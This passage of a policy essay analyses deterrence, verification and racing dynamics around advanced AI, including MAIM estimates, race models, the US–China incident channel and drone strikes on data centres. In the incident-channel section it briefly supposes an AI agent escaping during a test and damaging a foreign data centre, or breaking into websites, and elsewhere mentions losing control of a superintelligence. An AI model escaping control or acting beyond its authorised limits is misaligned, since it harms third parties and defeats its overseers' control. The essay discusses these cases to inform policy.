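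Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to the inputs, rising to 39 percent if each estimate is ten points higher and falling to 15 percent if each is ten points lower. The claims also affect one another, as Delaney acknowledges, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The estimate is most useful for showing that MAIM depends on several uncertain steps. The 25 percent also counts only the cases where the threat works. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

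The closest study of the second step is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that push states towards preventive war and apply them to AI. They are more doubtful than Hendrycks and colleagues that a preventive attack would happen. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place the two works at opposite ends of opinion on the question. Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful, because they find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed state over work that looks harmless. But they think a government might attack if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion, much as the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

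Much therefore depends on what leaders believe about AI. Discussing the revised RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the AI research newsletter Import AI argued that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack. Conversely, Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, though they may also neglect the danger of losing control.

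Katzke and Futerman cite a wargame about a race for transformative AI in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war with the leading state. This is some evidence that losing a race can tempt a state to attack, but the organisers had built a race into the game.

The claim that MAIM already describes relations between the superpowers has little support so far. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither government seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small advances, so there would be no single moment when one side had to act or lose. If AI research suddenly accelerated, both governments could change their minds.

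A government would have much less reason to attack a rival's data centres if it were confident that nuclear deterrence would survive. V in the test would be smaller, because the rival's success would no longer threaten the government's survival. In his contribution to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal, and he thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

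### A race or a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman think states could avoid both the race and the attacks by agreeing not to build superintelligence. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that nobody raced and would race only if it expected the other to. Each side would prefer no race because even the winner might start a war, lose control of its AI or see a few people use it to seize power at home. Many people instead treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

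Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is better if

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 11 percent. With so low a threshold, even poor verification could support an agreement. But the result depends on how little the lone racer gains. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 percent confident in the other. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough.

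Another of their examples is more demanding. The United States believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would race unless verification brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. This is a much higher standard than one would expect from the payoffs, and it shows why governments that sincerely dislike the race might still need good inspections.

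### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but a state will refuse them if they might learn its other secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this trade-off the main reason arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the trade-off is hardest to manage when a technology has similar civilian and military uses and is deeply built into a country's economy and armed forces.

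Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general looks hopeless by this standard. They are more optimistic about a ban limited to superintelligence, because building superintelligence today would require the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy yet depends on it. States could also keep military AI at other sites so that inspectors would not see it. The approach would become much less reliable if better algorithms or training across many small sites made the largest data centres unnecessary.

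Several proposals would let inspectors learn about a project without learning everything:

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and energy records | Large data centres | What they are computing |
| Chips that report their location | Whether known chips have moved | Chips outside the scheme, and better algorithms |
| Controls built into chips | Whether a site follows agreed limits | Hardware without the controls |
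| AI inspectors | Whether code and commands break the rules | Work done at undeclared sites |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Projects whose staff stay loyal |

The AI inspectors would examine code on site and report only whether the project complied. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the idea as speculative. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector, and Arnold objects that it may arrive only after the dangerous progress has happened. Hardware controls avoid some of this difficulty because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model. But a count shows only how much computing a state could do, and better algorithms would let the state do more with the same chips.

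Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would make states more willing to accept inspections. This is plausible for a state with nothing to hide, since inspections might save its project from attack. But the rival would also learn from the inspections where to strike. Iran gave this reason for keeping inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites, and a state that expected sabotage might refuse inspections too.

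### Should states keep their projects easy to spy on?

Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should also favour deliberately limiting security at AI companies. The most demanding security standard aims to keep out even the best-equipped intelligence services. If laboratories stopped short of that standard, rivals could see what they were doing and would be less likely to panic. Cyberattacks would also be more effective, so a worried rival would have less reason to use missiles.

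A spy who can see a project can often steal from it. Katzke and Futerman say this creates a dilemma for the United States, because China can keep pace by copying if its spies can get in, and may feel it has to attack if they can't. For those who want to prevent a dangerous gap between the two countries, theft may be the lesser evil. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful models away from terrorists, so security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals but weak enough to let in a foreign intelligence service. That level would be hard to maintain because attackers' skills keep changing.

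Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse, hide and fortify their own systems in case either breaks the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI systems more resilient, with the aim of avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI instead of winning the race to it.

Unlike a hidden submarine, a hidden AI project does not reassure a rival that fears what the project will become. Hiding it would therefore make most sense if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual. If progress came in a sudden leap, secrecy could give a mildly concerned rival a reason to strike. Protecting the project without secrecy, such as with spare power supplies and copies of important data, would be less likely to provoke a strike.

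### Promising not to use an advantage

Governments might also reduce the danger by changing what rivals expect them to do with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use it peacefully. Patell and Guest agree that such a promise would be hard to believe if superintelligence made the United States so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. A later president might also have different aims from the one who made the promise.

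But they argue that real rivals would be uncertain, and so would need less reassurance. A rival might doubt that superintelligence could give anyone decisive power, that the United States would get there first, or that it would use that power to destroy other governments. Suppose it puts each of these chances at 50 percent. The combined danger is then 12.5 percent. If it would attack at anything above 10 percent, the United States would only have to persuade it to lower the third estimate to 30 percent, which would bring the total down to 7.5. (These numbers are invented, and they treat the three doubts as independent.)

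Public promises are the simplest measure. Patell and Guest also discuss rules requiring AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that would prevent a model from having certain capabilities. Such a rule is useful to a rival only if the rival can check that the model follows it and that the government has no second model without it. Promises therefore raise the problem of verification again, though a partly verified promise might be enough for a rival that was already unsure.

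### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials have been discussing an emergency channel for AI since 2023. The United States sent a large delegation to talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American restrictions on technology exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in 2026 after Anthropic, an American AI company, developed Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments.

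At a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records that the two governments described the channel in nearly the same words, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence". Neither description defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

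VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on likely uses of the channel. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, thinks a government might send a notice if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. That government would first need rules requiring AI companies to report such events, and the two governments would have to agree on how serious an event must be to warrant a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

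The channel could help most when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing could take this for the start of a sabotage campaign. A prompt warning, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation. The warning would be less convincing if it came after China found the damage, because a saboteur would also claim the damage was an accident.

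As announced, the agreement does not require either government to say how advanced its AI is, open a data centre to inspectors or report the start of an intelligence recursion. Mistrust would make such steps difficult. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models in the same month as the summit, and China rejected the charge. China has also objected to safety measures that could stop it from catching up.

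When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This might make an accidental war less likely if both armed forces follow it. But the agreement covers how governments use AI, not what they are building, which is MAIM's concern. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Those restrictions slow China's AI development without an attack, but they also give China a reason to develop more efficient algorithms, the kind of progress that outsiders find hardest to see.

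## AI companies and hidden progress

An AI company cannot practise deterrence as a state does. It has no armed forces, the law forbids it to attack a rival's data centre, and courts and governments can demand its documents. But the theory's ideas about private information still apply, because each company knows more about its own unreleased models than about its rivals'. Its guess about how advanced those rival models are affects how much risk it will take to stay ahead.

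### A race between teams that can cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. The players are development teams, and the race runs as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
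3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity is 0 for a team that does not mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

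Take two companies with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that capability. A rival that follows this rule has a score somewhere between 0 and 1, so a company's chance of winning equals its own score. It therefore wants to maximise

safety × (capability − safety)

which is largest when safety is half of capability. A company with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety of 0.75, and a rival with 1.2 chooses 0.6. The stronger company wins, with a 25 percent chance of disaster.

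Disclosing both companies' capabilities makes this close race more dangerous, but it would make a lopsided one safer. In the close race, the weaker company would drop all its precautions to win, which would give it a score of 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger one could set its safety no higher than about 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise to 70 percent. If the weaker company's capability were 0.3 instead of 1.2, the stronger one could see that it was in no danger of losing and choose complete safety.

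The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues provide give the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, capability up to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
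| Two teams, enmity 0.5, capability up to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, disclosure makes the race safer on average. Differences in capability are small there, so a weak team that does not know its rival's capability has good reason to gamble. If it knows that it is well behind, and does not hate the rival too much, it does better to let the rival win safely.

The race is safest when teams do not know their own capability, because a team that cuts corners may spoil a race it would have won anyway. Such ignorance is somewhat plausible because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, researchers know their resources but not how hard AI will be to build. Pruet and colleagues add that a model may fail at a task with little computing power and succeed with more, which makes it harder to know what the model can do.

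### Adding luck to the race

In that model, the player with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same choice between safety and speed but lets the weaker side win by luck. Its players are two states, though the reasoning could apply to two companies. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. By the paper's formula, a side whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 86 percent if it is 6.

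In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, disclosure is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains little, so two sides that know they are close can both be careful without giving up much. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field and high when researchers are improving something that already works. Leading AI companies now mostly improve existing methods, which suggests a fairly decisive race, but nobody has measured this.

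The missile race of the late 1950s shows that a false claim of progress can speed a rival up. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

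Two extensions of the model matter for companies. In the first, the loser's work can also cause a disaster, and both sides take less care because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This fits AI well, since several companies run powerful models at once. In the second, a disaster would be worse for both sides, and safety tends to improve. Courts could make a disaster worse for companies by making them pay for the harm they cause, although a company cannot pay more than it has.

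Both models leave out choices that real companies have. In the models, a team cannot publish its progress, lie about it or spy on a rival, and there is only one prize. In practice, a company that comes second can still sell its product, so enmity between companies may be lower than between hostile states. The models are therefore a poor basis for telling a company when to publish, but they show that more openness is not always safer. A government could avoid part of the problem by requiring companies to report their progress to a regulator but not to one another. The government would then know enough to step in without the companies learning more about their rivals.

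### What outsiders could not see in 2026

In 2026 the public often learned what an unreleased model could do only when its owner published a result. On 16 October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing belief about how slowly computers must solve the logic problem 3-SAT. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*, OpenAI published its result on 26 October and Anthropic followed within hours. Anthropic credited an internal Claude model. For ten days, both companies had a refutation that outsiders didn't know about.

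The announcements revealed that the gap between the two companies was very small. In a race that gives the winner a decisive advantage, revealing a small gap encourages cutting corners more than other kinds of disclosure do. There is no public evidence that either company became less careful, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if one had.

Anthropic had published several such results by the end of the year:

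- In July it published an attack on a digital signature scheme and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Both came from Mythos, which was still unreleased, as *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) notes.
- In November an "internal research" model proved Valiant's conjecture, a 47-year-old problem about the limits of efficient calculation, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.
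- In December it published a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind new encryption standards. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that it is far too slow to break them in practice.

Earlier in the year, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *AI #162* that OpenAI was showing off what its unreleased models could do in mathematics and Anthropic was not. He thought this was a choice, but also that Anthropic was relatively weak in mathematics. Rivals could learn little from Anthropic's silence because either explanation was consistent with it.

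The cryptographic results show why hidden progress at AI companies matters for security. A practical method for breaking a common cipher would be a clandestine capability. If a company's model found such a method, the company would decide whom to tell first, unless a government intervened.

Rumours can also set off a race. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI began the work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with an Anthropic employee and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. Its agents had a solution about 88 hours after they started. A story that an Anthropic model had already solved the problem was false, Fortune (2026) reported. A hurried proof endangers nobody, but a company might react in the same way to a rumour about a rival's next model. Emery-Xu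 and colleagues cite the more serious precedent of the atomic bomb, for which Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### What company reports leave out

Companies publish some details of how their unreleased models reach these results. OpenAI reported that its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The cost of running the internal model is unknown, but Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a released model.

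In August, Anthropic described how an unreleased version of Claude had found a new bound in work related to the Riemann hypothesis. The model's first 650 ideas all failed. After an employee told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and succeeded. Anyone who judged the model by its first attempt would have underestimated it.

Figures like these help judge how much effort a result took, but they do not show when the company finished training the model, what else the model can do or what precautions staff take when using it. A published result therefore shows only the minimum of the company's capabilities.

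A proof is also convenient to reveal. Green and Long's theory of clandestine capabilities predicts disclosure when rivals would find it hard to respond. A computer can check a proof, which makes the model's ability believable, and the proof does not show how the company trained the model. But rivals do learn that the problem can be solved, which may be enough to encourage them.

AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) asked three researchers who had worked on the exponential time hypothesis about companies deciding what to publish and when. Ramamohan Paturi said that releasing a proof does not give others equal access to the tool that found it. Russell Impagliazzo wanted access to the model itself, as the closest substitute for hearing a human explain how they found the answer.

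Pruet and colleagues argue that governments need technical facts from AI companies, much as Cold War strategists needed them from nuclear scientists. Many of those scientists worked for the government, which could ask them directly, but an AI company may have commercial reasons to withhold information or exaggerate how fast it is progressing.

### Data centres under fire

Hidden progress matters less to an attacker that only wants to damage a visible building. On 1 March 2026, the day after Israel and the United States began their war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first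 confirmed military attack on a cloud company of Amazon's size.

*Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon declined to comment. An American contractor said the more sensitive government work stays in the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected.

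Amazon's sites had guards, fences and cameras, which are no use against drones. Its main protection was spare capacity: it divides each region into at least three separate zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. This works well against accidents. If each of three zones had a 1 percent daily chance of failing, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together on about 3 days in 10,000. But an attacker can choose to hit two at once, and Iran knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruption.

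According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline in September, and OpenAI had not yet signed a lease at a huge data centre complex planned for Abu Dhabi. The attack may be one reason OpenAI had not signed, but the article does not establish this.

Iran was already at war with the United States when it made these strikes, and Amazon's data centres host many kinds of online service, so this was not the kind of attack MAIM describes, which aims to stop a rival's AI project. As with the missiles aimed at Dimona, an American threat to retaliate had little force because Iran was already under attack. The strikes show that private ownership does not protect a data centre in wartime, and that a few drones can put one out of use for months.

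### Who would deter an attack on a company?

A company can make an attack less useful by spreading its work across distant regions and keeping copies of important data. This is a form of deterrence by denial. Only a government can credibly threaten punishment, and the American government has not made clear when it would do so on behalf of a private AI company.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls on Washington to decide how it would respond to an attack on a private AI company. The paper argues that foreign governments may reasonably see such an attack as an acceptable risk, because Washington has not said what it would do. No American office is responsible for setting out a response. The paper, published in July, draws on a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects. They ranked a national strategy for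 deterring theft and sabotage of AI assets first in importance, but it was not among the ten most cost-effective projects.

They propose a detailed, mostly secret policy for officials and a shorter, vaguer public statement. The responses might include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. Such threats are more believable than a nuclear reply to a stolen model, but they have to be severe enough. Suppose a stolen model is worth 100 to the thief, the United States has an 80 percent chance of identifying the culprit, and it would then respond half the time. The penalty would have to exceed 250 to deter the theft. If a clear commitment raised the chance of a response to 90 percent, a penalty of about 140 would be enough. (These numbers are invented.)

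Gekker and colleagues say that the United States can usually tell who carried out a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this in public. It would therefore have to decide in advance whether to punish a government that denied responsibility.

A public promise also carries risks. Calling AI companies strategic assets tells enemies that the companies are valuable and perhaps vulnerable, as the agenda acknowledges. The promise could also commit the United States to more than it intends. American companies own data centres in many countries, and a promise that covered those in the Gulf might oblige Washington to respond to an attack on foreign soil that harmed no Americans. A promise limited to American soil would leave the sites that Iran hit no safer than before.
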